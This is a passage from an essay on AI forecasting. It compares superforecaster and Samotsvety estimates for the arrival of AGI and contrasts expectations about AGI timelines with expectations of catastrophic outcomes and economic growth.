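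Even that change is small compared with the disagreement between forecasters. Hadshar compares the superforecasters' 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists with a 31% chance of AGI by the same year from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records. The two groups used different definitions, and Samotsvety answered in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release. But no reasonable weight on the fast cases would raise a forecast from 1% to 31%.

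Some of the apparent dispute about timelines is about what happens after AGI arrives. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. They also gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, which was fairly close to the concerned group's 40%.

The XPT forecasts have the same pattern. The superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100, but less than a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before then. A forecaster with those views could count every fast arrival from the Wright brothers to AlphaFold as evidence, move their AGI forecast ten years earlier, and still expect fairly ordinary economic growth this century.
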